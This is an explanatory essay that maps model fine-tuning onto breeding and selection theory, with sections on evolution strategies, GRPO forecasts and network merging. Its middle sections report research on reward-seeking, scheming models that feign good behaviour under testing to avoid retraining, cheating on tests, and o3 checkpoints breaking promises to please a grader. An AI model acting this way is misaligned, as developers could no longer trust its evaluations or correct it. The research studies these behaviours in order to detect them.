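Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small language models with two methods in which a model learns from problems it generates itself, with rewards based only on the task. The models refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests before training and about 70–75% after 500 training steps. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

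We can roughly compare this with selection by reusing the standard deviation of about 2 percentage points derived earlier from Chang and colleagues' figures. One round of truncation selection directly on refusal would then change the average by about 1 point, compared with 25 points from 500 steps of training. The models and tests differ, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

To prevent the loss, Liu and colleagues identified features of the model's internal activity that cause it to refuse, which made up less than 2% of the total. During training, they penalised changes in these features and left the others free. This preserved refusals better than adding a separate reward for safe answers, and the model lost little ability on the task. They located the features only once, in the original model, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning largely preserves such structures. Some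 parts of a network may therefore have fairly stable effects, even though individual weights are not loci.

In the two-weight example with Y = b − a, an engineer could remove from each gradient step the part that changes Y, a method that resembles the breeder's restricted index. The remaining step raises a and b by 0.15 each, so Y stays constant and X rises by 0.45 instead of 0.50. The calculation requires the slopes of Y, so the method can protect a trait only if somebody has measured that trait or something closely connected to it.

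### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies combine features of selection and gradient descent. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. **Perturb.** Make N altered versions of the model by adding small random numbers to every weight.
2. **Evaluate.** Let each version answer the training questions and calculate its reward.
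3. **Standardise.** Subtract the average reward from each version's reward and divide by the standard deviation.
4. **Average.** Multiply each version's random changes by its standardised reward, average the results, and add a multiple of this average to the original weights.

The update can be written as:

Δw = α × (1/N) × ΣZ_n ε_n

Here ε_n is the list of random numbers for version n before scaling, Z_n is that version's standardised reward, and α sets the size of the update. A version with a below-average reward moves the weights in the opposite direction to its changes. Unlike PBT, which keeps some networks whole and discards the others, this procedure merges information from all the versions into one model.

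Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared the method with reinforcement learning, which can also be seen as selection, among a model's own answers. GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods they tested, samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make those with above-average rewards more likely. With only 30 altered versions of each model per round, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. GRPO with 30 answers per question raised it by 21.4 points.

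They also looked for side effects by rewarding answers for being close in length to the shortest correct answer, whether or not they were correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless there was a sufficient penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did so in their experiments, even without a penalty, possibly because evolution strategies reward a region of weights rather than a single point, so a trick that works only for very particular weights gets little reward. They measured general change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same text. At similar rewards, it was 0.81 for evolution strategies and 1.59 for GRPO. They took the lower value as a sign that the model kept its other abilities, but they did not test those abilities.

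### Do evolution strategies cause more forgetting?

The equations give some reason to expect the opposite. On average, the update is a gradient step, so its systematic effect on other traits follows ηJJᵀβ, as in ordinary training. But the average of 30 random changes also leaves a random remainder in every weight. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, show that if most weights have little effect on the reward, these remainders add up to a random walk. After T rounds, the expected squared distance from the starting weights is:

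α²Td/N

where d is the number of weights. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. The formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 rounds and 173.2 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. By comparison, GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 to 1.8.

This random walk corresponds to drift in breeding, and a larger population reduces both. Four times as many altered versions would halve the distance it covers. The walk may harm other abilities, depending on how sensitive they are to the weights it changes.

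Three studies from 2026 compared the two methods on abilities outside the training task. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*) trained a model on 200 Countdown puzzles and tested it on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in succession, with 200 examples each, and tested its general knowledge with MMLU and its instruction-following with IFEval. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*) trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points except for HellaSwag.

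| Study | Weight movement relative to GRPO | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | About 1,000 times | HellaSwag: about 10% lower | Stable |
| Hoy and colleagues | 87–107 times | MMLU: −3.7; IFEval: +2.2 | MMLU: +0.8; IFEval: −1.3 |
| Ba and colleagues | 41–44 times | Average of five tasks: −0.5 to +1.5 | +0.7 to +2.3 |

Abdi and colleagues found that the model kept losing performance on other tasks after it had stopped improving on Countdown. A random walk would produce this pattern, because it continues when the reward no longer provides a useful direction. In further support, Hoy and colleagues found that moving a model's weights in random directions reduced its accuracy on other tests in much the same way as moving them in the direction that evolution strategies had taken.

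Fine-tuning can have a positive side effect on one trait and a negative one on another. In three runs with evolution strategies, accuracy on chemistry questions rose from 64% to 69% before the model had trained on any chemistry. But its accuracy on Countdown, the first task, fell from 75% to 65% by the end of the training sequence, while a model trained with GRPO kept what it had learned.

Ba and colleagues dispute that large weight changes necessarily cause forgetting. When they reset the smaller changes to zero (78–93% of all changes in their four models), accuracy on the training task remained broadly stable. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. That may be partly right, but Abdi and colleagues used the same 200 puzzles for both methods, and only evolution strategies caused forgetting. Another possible explanation is that other abilities suffer only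 once the weights move beyond a certain distance. The study with the clearest loss was also the one in which evolution strategies moved the weights furthest relative to GRPO, although the studies also used different models and tests.

Even a single ability can improve on one measure and decline on another. The table's figures for Ba and colleagues are based on one answer per question. When the models had 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer, evolution strategies raised the average on the five tasks by 0.2 to 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 0.1 to 1.6 points. GRPO made every model more accurate on its first attempt but less varied in its answers, so the models solved fewer problems when given 32 attempts.

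A control run could separate the effects of the random walk from those of the task. The program would perturb and average as usual but assign rewards at random, like a breeder keeping an unselected line. The weights would move almost as far, but without a systematic direction. If HellaSwag accuracy fell as much as in normal training, the random walk would explain the drop, and a larger population should reduce it. If accuracy remained stable in the control, the drop in normal training would be a correlated response to training on the puzzles, and a larger population would not prevent it.

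## Reinforcement learning as selection among a model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning usually trains a single model, but every batch involves selection. The model samples several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that a grader scores highly. These answers are the population, and a trait's frequency is the share of answers that show it. If 30 of 100 answers end with an offer of further help, that trait has a frequency of 30%.

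PBT selects whole networks, and a copy inherits every trait of its parent, including untested ones. In reinforcement learning, the program discards each answer after scoring it, and only the adjusted weights influence the next batch. Selection can therefore act only on traits that appear in scored answers, while other traits change as side effects because the same weights produce them. A PBT population can run out of variation within a few rounds, whereas a model produces new, varied answers in every batch until training has made one answer almost certain.

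### Forecasting a behaviour from the starting model

The AI company Reflection borrowed from population genetics to forecast how reinforcement learning would change its language model Beam. Other developers had found that most safety-relevant behaviours are already in place after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. According to Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), the fine-tuned model does predict these behaviours, but their frequency can change dramatically afterwards. The forecast therefore uses two measurements of the fine-tuned model:

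- π is the share of answers that show the behaviour.
- g, the selective advantage, is how much higher those answers score than the alternatives, in standard deviations of the rewards for the same question.

The equation predicts the behaviour's log-odds, L = ln(π/(1 − π)):

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π)

Here t is training time and κη is a single constant for how fast the model learns under the training recipe. A behaviour with a positive g becomes more common, one with a negative g becomes rarer, and one with a g near zero stays at its starting frequency.

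We can reconstruct the equation from how GRPO works. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for answers to the same question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

1. Advantages average zero, and answers with the behaviour average g more than the rest. Their mean advantage must therefore be (1 − π)g, and that of the other answers −πg.
2. Reflection assumes that the log-weight of a behaviour, which sets how likely the model is to produce it, grows by κη times its share times its mean advantage. That equals κηg π(1 − π).
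3. By the same rule, the log-weight of the alternatives falls by κηg π(1 − π).
4. The log-odds is the difference between the two log-weights, so it grows by twice this amount.

The result closely resembles the correlated-response formula. A trait that is either present or absent has a standard deviation of σ_B = √(π(1 − π)), and its correlation with reward is r = gσ_B. Substituting these gives:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη r σ_B

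As in CR_Y = i h_X h_Y r_A σ_PY, the response is the strength of selection times a correlation times the standard deviation of the second trait. A behaviour can respond to selection even if the grader doesn't score it. For example, if the grader rewards thoroughness and more thorough answers tend to have more bullet points, bullet points have a positive g.

Unlike in breeding, rare behaviours spread very slowly. When a gene variant has a constant advantage, its log-odds rises at a constant rate, however rare it is. Reflection's equation has an additional factor of π(1 − π), because a gradient step can reinforce a behaviour only when the model samples it. The table shows how long a behaviour takes to reach half of all answers, relative to one that starts at 10%, if g stays constant.

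| Starting share | Reflection's equation | Ordinary selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 76 | 3.1 |

Unwanted behaviours disappear slowly for the same reason. Under Reflection's equation, reducing one from 10% to 1% takes about seven times as long as reducing it from 50% to 10%.

Reflection fitted κη on one completed run and reused it for the others. It measured π and g before training, using a few dozen groups of scored answers. With these values, the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. Reflection then used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting and templated answers.

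This takes much less compute than the equivalent measurement for PBT, where an engineer would need about 85 separately trained networks to detect a correlation of 0.3. In reinforcement learning, each answer counts as an individual, and a few dozen groups contain hundreds of answers. But the method can only forecast behaviours that somebody has thought of and built a grader to detect.

The selective advantage can also change during training. Suppose a habit adds 0.1 to the reward, and rewards for the same question have a standard deviation of 0.5, mostly because some answers are right and others wrong. Then g is 0.2. Once the model gets most answers right and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.2, g for the same habit is 0.5. A forecast based on the initial g would underestimate how fast the habit spreads later.

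### Why reward rises with its own standard deviation

Reflection also applied the idea to the reward itself. If R is the average reward and σ_R the standard deviation of rewards for the same question, then:

dR/dt = κησ_R

This follows from the selection term of the Price equation if each answer's probability changes in proportion to its advantage. An answer's fitness is then 1 + κη(R_n − R)/σ_R, where R_n is its reward. The covariance of this fitness with reward is κησ_R²/σ_R, or κησ_R. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, similarly splits each update into selection and transmission terms.

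In breeding terms, this is R = ih²σ_P, the breeder's equation with S replaced by iσ_P. In both equations, selection gains more when candidates differ more, because the best are then further above the average. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO has the same effect as keeping a fixed share of animals, since the selection differential is then a fixed number of standard deviations.

As in PBT, the reliability of the scores takes the place of h², so a partly random grader reduces the lasting gain to κησ_R times that reliability. Errors that affect every answer to a question equally do not reduce the gain. Reflection's grader compared each answer with a reference answer, and the two always appeared in the same order for a given question, so a preference for whichever came first would cancel out within the group.

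If the reward is either 1 or 0, its standard deviation is 0.5 when the model answers correctly half the time, but only 0.1 when it does so 99% of the time. Reward therefore rises five times as fast in the first case. If every sampled answer is wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This sets a ceiling, pass@k, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts.

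Reflection tested the equation on 318 training runs, in which the reward had several components aimed at different behaviours. The predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based on the pass@k ceiling alone. The equation therefore accounted for 62% of the variance in gains (0.79 squared), and the ceiling for 21%. This strongly supports the role of the standard deviation. However, the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were doubled. The gains were also direct responses, because they were in the rewards used for selection, and breeders forecast direct responses more reliably than correlated ones.

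Reflection's two equations predict different speeds of progress. When the reward is 1 or 0, giving the right answer is a behaviour with g = 1/√(π(1 − π)), and the behaviour equation predicts progress 2π(1 − π) times as fast as the reward equation does. This is half as fast when the model is right 50% of the time, and about a fifth as fast when it is right 10% of the time. The predictions differ because the behaviour equation includes the extra penalty for rarity, while the reward equation assumes ordinary selection. The equations are therefore more reliable for predicting direction than timing, especially for rare behaviours.

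*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* gives some support for treating training as selection among existing behaviours. It tracked patterns of reasoning during reinforcement learning and found that each pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable, while training changed how often the model used it. Performance therefore improved mainly because the model used the more successful patterns more often.

### Creating variation for selection to use

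Selection has few examples to reinforce when the starting model almost never shows a behaviour. Reflection met this problem when it tried to teach Beam to decline factual questions it could not answer. Beam rarely declined at first, so Reflection added examples to the fine-tuning stage, about two-thirds of them refusals to guess and one-third correct answers. Similarly, a breeder whose herd rarely shows a trait might bring in animals from another herd.

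The reward was then 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only if the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. Reflection sampled 16 answers to each candidate question and discarded the question if all 16 received the same reward. Training reduced the rate of confident errors, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly the same.

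Longer reasoning made Beam more likely to commit to a wrong answer, and reinforcement learning also reduced this effect. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers after long reasoning to 41% of the questions it declined after brief reasoning. Afterwards, the figure was 12%.

An earlier five-level reward had favoured confident correct answers over hedged ones. The grader inferred confidence from wording, and the trained model learned to exploit this. Selection therefore acted on wording, which was only partly related to whether the model was likely to be right.

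### Follow-up questions that spread to other tasks

Selection in one task can also change behaviour in another. Reflection trained Beam's alignment teacher, one of two specialised models it later merged, on tasks where the model used software tools to help a simulated user. The user sometimes left out necessary information, so some tasks required follow-up questions. After this training, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

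Reflection responded by adding two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalised unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions and self-praise. The other penalised answers that withheld something, for example by asking for clarification when the model could have answered. Reflection weighted each type of fault according to how often human labels agreed with the grader's reports of it, much as a selection index gives more weight to reliable measurements. It then multiplied the original reward by the two graders' factors. The unwanted questions became less common.

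Measuring g in conversations alone could have given the wrong forecast. Suppose that follow-up questions have a g of +1 in tool tasks and −0.1 in conversations, that they are equally frequent in both, and that the model trains equally on both. Suppose also that 30% of any change in tool tasks carries over to conversations. The pressure on follow-up questions in conversations is then:

−0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = +0.2

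They become more common in conversations even though the graders there slightly disfavour them, just as the finches' bills grew longer despite selection for shorter ones. To hold them steady, g in conversations would have to be −0.3. An engineer would therefore need to measure the selective advantage in every task and how far changes carry over between tasks.

### Motives that earn the same reward

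Graders score what a model does, and different motives can lead to the same action. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply selection to the computations inside a model that influence its actions, which they call cognitive patterns. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. They describe three kinds of motive that could all earn the maximum reward:

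- **Reward-seeking.** The model chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris place this in a wider class of motives aimed at being selected.
- **Scheming.** The model has some other long-term goal and seeks reward as a means of gaining influence after training.
- **A mixture of narrow motives.** The model might want to pass tests when it writes code, for example, and to sound polite when it chats.

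The motive that developers intended may get less reward than any of these. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, a model that tries to pass every test scores higher than one that tries to write the program the user wanted. But a higher reward doesn't guarantee that training will select a motive. Training stops long before it fully optimises behaviour, and Mallen and Shlegeris note that many models probably finish training without learning some ways of cheating that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. The outcome also depends on what they call implicit priors, which include the influence of pretraining and possibly a tendency for training to favour simpler motives.

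Developers add another round of selection when they test a model and decide whether to deploy or retrain it. For example, they might offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A strict reward-seeker would accept, even though the developers would then train the tendency away, while a model that sought lasting influence would refuse in order to avoid detection. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the behavioral selection model omits an important process, an AI's reflection on its own motives, which may change them.

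When two motives lead to the same behaviour in training, their starting frequencies can decide which one prevails. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model in which training raises the log-weight of each option in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities of two options that both earn reward r, and let r̄ be the average reward over all options. Their ratio then changes as follows:

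d ln(p_1/p_2)/dt = (p_1 − p_2)(r − r̄)

As long as some options earn less than r, the right-hand side is positive whenever p_1 exceeds p_2, so the more common option's lead grows. Ordinary selection would leave the ratio of p_1 to p_2 unchanged, because the two options are equally fit.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time. In 6% of its answers it succeeds because it wants to help the user, and in 4% because it wants the reward. Geodesic's equations then give the following results.

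| Success rate | Share of successes due to wanting to help |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |

If the starting shares were reversed, wanting the reward would account for 92% of successes at the end. The success rate would follow the same path in both cases, so someone reading the training record could not distinguish them. The difference would appear only in situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

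Chance, like the starting frequencies, can influence which option takes over. Geodesic also simulated training with two equally common, equally rewarded options. The one the model sampled more often in the first few steps tended to take over, especially with small batches and large updates. Training reinforces this early chance difference, whereas genetic drift in a herd has no preferred direction from one generation to the next.

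A large enough difference in reward eventually outweighs the starting frequencies. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and cheating always works. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to solve the tasks honestly, then switches to cheating with enough further training. A test partway through would be misleading about the final result.

Geodesic presents these results as intuitions rather than evidence about language models. The equations treat each motive as a separate option with its own weight, but motives in a real network share parameters and may be active together.

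### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* examines when training should produce a model that reasons about its reward rather than one that simply learns actions that earn it. Its toy model divides answers into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. Both kinds can eventually reach the maximum score, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Reasoning about reward spreads when the answers that involve it already score higher or improve faster with practice.

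Some of what the model learns in one training environment carries over to others. A trick for one type of puzzle may be of little use elsewhere, while working out what a grader rewards may help in many environments. To illustrate the consequence, suppose we divide a fixed amount of training equally among environments, and that 5% of what the model learns about local tricks carries over to each of the other environments, compared with 20% of what it learns about reward-seeking.

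| Environments | Effective practice per environment, local tricks | Effective practice per environment, reward-seeking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

As the number of environments rises, reward-seeking and local tricks both get less practice in each one, but local tricks lose more. In simulations in *Physics of RL*, greater variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it started very rare. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety this required, in a roughly straight-line relationship on logarithmic scales.

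The conclusion depends on reward-seeking carrying over at least as well as ordinary skills, which nobody has established. The toy model also assumes that practice without reward-seeking does nothing to improve answers that involve it. Relaxing this assumption would favour reward-seeking, because a model that knows how to program can use that skill to please a grader. A commenter on the post raised the opposite possibility, that training would be unlikely to favour reward-seeking if it relies entirely on ordinary skills and takes extra effort.

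*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. The researchers verified the framework on several models and reinforcement learning set-ups.

### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

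Reward-seeking is hard to observe because pleasing the grader and doing the task lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The more the two copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

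They applied this method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
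| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log-odds scale of Reflection's equation, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The trend also appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied between tests. In these tests, the documents described programming style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks.

A later checkpoint might simply respond more strongly to any document. Højmark and colleagues checked for this by contrasting the preferences of two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers. The differences in those tests stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so most of the increase was specific to graders. This comparison partly serves the purpose of a breeder's control line.

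The results fit the selection account but don't establish it, because they show that the trait increased without measuring its selective advantage. A more direct test would compare the rewards of answers that reason about the grader with those of other answers to the same question. This is practical because such answers are common. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of cases. Rewarding a related behaviour also appears to increase the trait. After gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was trained to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, up from 33.

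A small replication on another model did not find the increase that Højmark and colleagues had reported. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The training used verifiable rewards, which are based on checks such as whether an answer is correct.

The selection equations suggest possible reasons. Reward-seeking may have been rarer in Olmo 3 at the start of training, or the training may have been too short. By Reflection's equation, a run long enough to raise a behaviour's frequency from 10% to 50% would raise that of a behaviour with the same selective advantage from 1% to only 1.15%. A test with a few hundred answers could not detect that change.

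Reasoning about the grader may also have had a smaller selective advantage in Olmo's training. Such reasoning helps when the grader rewards something other than a good answer, or when the task leaves the grading criteria unclear. If Olmo's training checked well-defined answers, it would have helped little. Less varied training would also reduce the advantage if the toy models are right, and a less capable model may be worse at working out what a grader rewards.

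The results could also differ because of the measurement. The invented documents may have changed Olmo's beliefs less than o3's, in which case even a reward-seeking model would have shown little difference. Each study also followed a single lineage, so chance events early in training could have made the two develop differently.

Further experiments on Olmo 3 could distinguish some of these explanations, because its checkpoints are public. Researchers could fine-tune the starting model to reason about the grader in 10% of its answers, then repeat the reinforcement learning. If the share rose, the behaviour had probably been too rare in the original run for selection to act on. If the share stayed at 10%, the behaviour's selective advantage was close to zero, and longer training on the same tasks would be unlikely to make it more common. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with more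 varied tasks and the same amount of training, which would directly test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL*.

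## Merging networks as a substitute for recombination

Breeders can often separate a good trait from a bad one by crossing two lines. Suppose one barley line yields well but catches a fungal disease, and another yields poorly but resists it. Recombination reshuffles the parents' chromosomes, so some descendants carry the high-yield variants of the first line and the resistance variants of the second, and the breeder keeps those plants. This works when the traits occur together because of linkage disequilibrium, but not when the same gene affects both (pleiotropy).

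### Choosing barley crosses

The genetic correlation between two traits can differ greatly from one cross to another. Neyhart, Lorenz and Smith (2019), in *Multi-trait Improvement by Predicting Genetic Correlations in Breeding Crosses*, tested whether breeders could use this to choose parents. In the inbred lines descended from two parents, the genetic covariance between traits X and Y is the sum of this term over every pairing of a gene for X with a gene for Y:

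a_X a_Y × (1 − 2c)/(1 + 2c)

Here a_X and a_Y are the effects of the two genes, and c is the recombination rate between them. An effect is positive if the variant that raises the trait comes from the first parent, and negative if it comes from the second. A pair of genes has full weight if they never recombine, 82% at c = 0.05, a third at c = 0.25, and none at c = 0.5.

Neyhart and colleagues simulated ten cycles of breeding, starting from the genetic data of real barley lines. In each cycle, they made 20 crosses, produced 50 lines from each and selected among the lines on X alone. They compared two ways of choosing the crosses. The first used the predicted family average for X. The second used a forecast for both traits, with the predicted genetic correlation serving to estimate how selection on X would change Y. Choosing crosses by the second method increased the total gain by 11–27%, mostly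 by improving Y.

When the initial correlation was −0.5 and came from linkage, this choice of crosses prevented the decline in Y that otherwise occurred. When the correlation came from pleiotropy, it only reduced the decline. Changing the initial correlation from +0.5 to −0.5 reduced the total gain by about 20% under linkage and about 100% under pleiotropy.

The correlation is hard to predict. In real barley, early-flowering plants tended to have more severe disease, with a genetic correlation of −0.84 between severity and flowering date. Of 330,078 possible crosses, more than 2,400 had a predicted correlation in the favourable direction. In up to 26 real families, the agreement between predicted and observed correlations was 0.41 for flowering date and height, and did not differ significantly from zero for the other two pairs of traits. A breeder with this amount of data therefore could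 not count on gains as large as the simulated ones.

### Copying a network whole

Standard PBT copies whole networks, as if c were zero for every pair of genes, a condition geneticists call complete linkage. An accidental association therefore spreads as readily as one with a common cause.

Suppose network A answers 90% of test questions correctly but invents a source in 20% of its answers. Network B answers 70% correctly and invents a source in 2%. The engineer selects on accuracy alone. The table compares copying with an idealised form of recombination in which each offspring inherits each trait from a randomly chosen parent.

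| Inheritance | Possible offspring (accuracy, invented sources) | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole copies | 90%, 20% or 70%, 2% | 90%, 20% |
| Recombination, separate causes | 90%, 20%; 90%, 2%; 70%, 20%; or 70%, 2% | 90%, 11% |
| Recombination, one shared cause | 90%, 20% or 70%, 2% | 90%, 20% |

Copying raises the average rate of invented sources from 11% to 20%. If the two traits have separate causes, recombination leaves the average at 11%, and an engineer who also measures invented sources can choose the offspring that combines 90% on the other trait with a 2% rate of invented sources. If both traits come from a tendency to guess confidently, recombination can't separate them. Further training might stop network A from inventing sources, but PBT can't transfer network B's low rate to it.

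The disadvantage of copying grows with the number of differences between the two parents. Parents that differ in ten independent traits can have 1,024 kinds of offspring with recombination and only two without it.

### Why weights cannot simply be swapped

Recombination works in barley because the two parental chromosomes line up, with each gene opposite its counterpart. Networks have no such fixed genome. A network computes the same function whatever the order of the units in a layer, as Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, so unit 17 in one network may do the job of unit 301 in another.

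Two parent networks, each with two hidden units, illustrate the problem. Both compute x₁ + 2x₂. In parent A, unit 1 passes on x₁, unit 2 passes on x₂, and the output is unit 1 plus twice unit 2. Parent B has the same units in the opposite order, so its output is twice unit 1 plus unit 2.

- **Swapping.** A child with unit 1 from A and unit 2 from B, along with their connections, computes x₁ + x₁ = 2x₁. It ignores x₂ altogether.
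- **Averaging.** If we average every weight, both units pass on (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the output multiplies each by 1.5. The child computes 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂.

The parents never disagree, yet both children are wrong. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

One remedy is to reorder the units of one network until they match those of the other. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that a method called Git Re-Basin did this for two independently trained image classifiers, which could then be averaged with little loss of accuracy. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a class of simple linear networks, suitable reordering makes it possible to move between any two perfect solutions without increasing the error.

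In a breeding population, every network must be able to cross with every other. Sharma and colleagues argue that existing evidence supports only reordering units separately for each pair of networks, and the order that matches a network to one partner may not match it to another. Their experiments with three networks suggest that a common order may be possible when the layers are wide enough. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers fix some of each unit's weights in advance. The units are then no longer interchangeable, and each has something like a locus.

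### Networks with a common ancestor

The problem is much smaller for networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Their units start in the same positions, and moderate fine-tuning tends to leave them there. Such networks often have linear mode connectivity, which means that the error stays nearly constant along the straight line between their weights:

θ(λ) = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' weights, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Researchers usually take this as a sign that both networks lie in the same basin, so averaging their weights also works.

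In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues started their networks from different random weights, so averaging the networks would probably have failed early in a run. It might have worked later, once all the networks descended from one founder. When PBT is applied to language models, the networks usually share an ancestor from the start.

Averaging is still a poor substitute for recombination. If traits change roughly in a straight line between two related networks, the average network has the average of their traits. Averaging networks A and B, if they are related, would give 80% accuracy and 11% invented sources. Averaging random pairs from a large population halves the variance of each trait and the covariance between them. The correlation, which is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, stays the same. Plain averaging therefore reduces variation without weakening the correlation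 between traits. Critics of Darwin raised a similar objection in the 19th century, when many biologists thought offspring blended their parents' traits.

To separate two traits, a merge has to take different parts of the network from different parents. Suppose that the first half of the layers accounts for 80% of the difference in accuracy between A and B, and the second half for 80% of the difference in invented sources. If these effects add up, joining the first half of A to the second half of B gives:

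accuracy = 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86%

invented sources = 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.6%

If both differences were spread evenly over the layers, the same merge would give 80% and 11%, no better than averaging.

### Evolutionary merging

Researchers at Sakana AI combined merging with selection in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024). They merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. The program subtracted Mistral-7B's weights from each parent's weights to find what fine-tuning had changed. A merging recipe specified how many of each parent's changes to keep and how much to scale them. The population consisted of recipes rather than networks, and an evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 of them.

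The selection score was accuracy on 1,069 mathematics problems translated into Japanese. The table gives accuracy on 250 other problems, on which the model also had to reason in Japanese, and the average score on nine Japanese language tasks.

| Model | Japanese mathematics | Nine Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics parent, WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics parent, Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
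| Merge with standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Merge with evolved settings | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| WizardMath fine-tuned on the same problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The merged model beat all three parents because the test required two abilities, and each parent was weak in one of them. Its average on the nine tasks also rose, but one of them is a version of the mathematics test. On the other eight, it averaged 73.1, compared with 70.6 for the Japanese parent, although the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.1 to 65.7. Fine-tuning WizardMath on the same problems lowered its average on the nine tasks, so merging had better side effects in this experiment. Akiba and colleagues did not study alignment, but they warn that merged models inherit their parents' limitations and sometimes give incoherent answers.

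A later method from Sakana AI more closely resembles chromosomal crossover. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) keep a population of networks and merge two at a time, favouring pairs in which one parent does well on problems that the other gets wrong. The program picks a split point and a mixing ratio at random. The child might take 80% of its weights from parent A and 20% from parent B before the split, and the reverse after it. The child enters the population if it scores higher than the worst member.

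They merged a mathematics model with a model trained to shop on websites. Both abilities were part of the selection score.

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 |
| Merged, with split points | 40.2 | 86.8 |
| Merged, without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 |

Perfect recombination would have given scores of 74.2 and 88.9. The merged model kept nearly all of the shopping ability but lost almost half of the mathematical ability, and ended up midway between its parents. Split points raised the mathematics score by six points and lowered the shopping score by about one, so they separated the abilities only slightly.

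Merging can also use up variation quickly, as the halving of the variance suggests. In the same experiment, an ordinary genetic algorithm collapsed onto a single solution. Abrantes and colleagues avoided this by making networks share the credit for each problem, so a network got more credit for solving problems that few others could solve.

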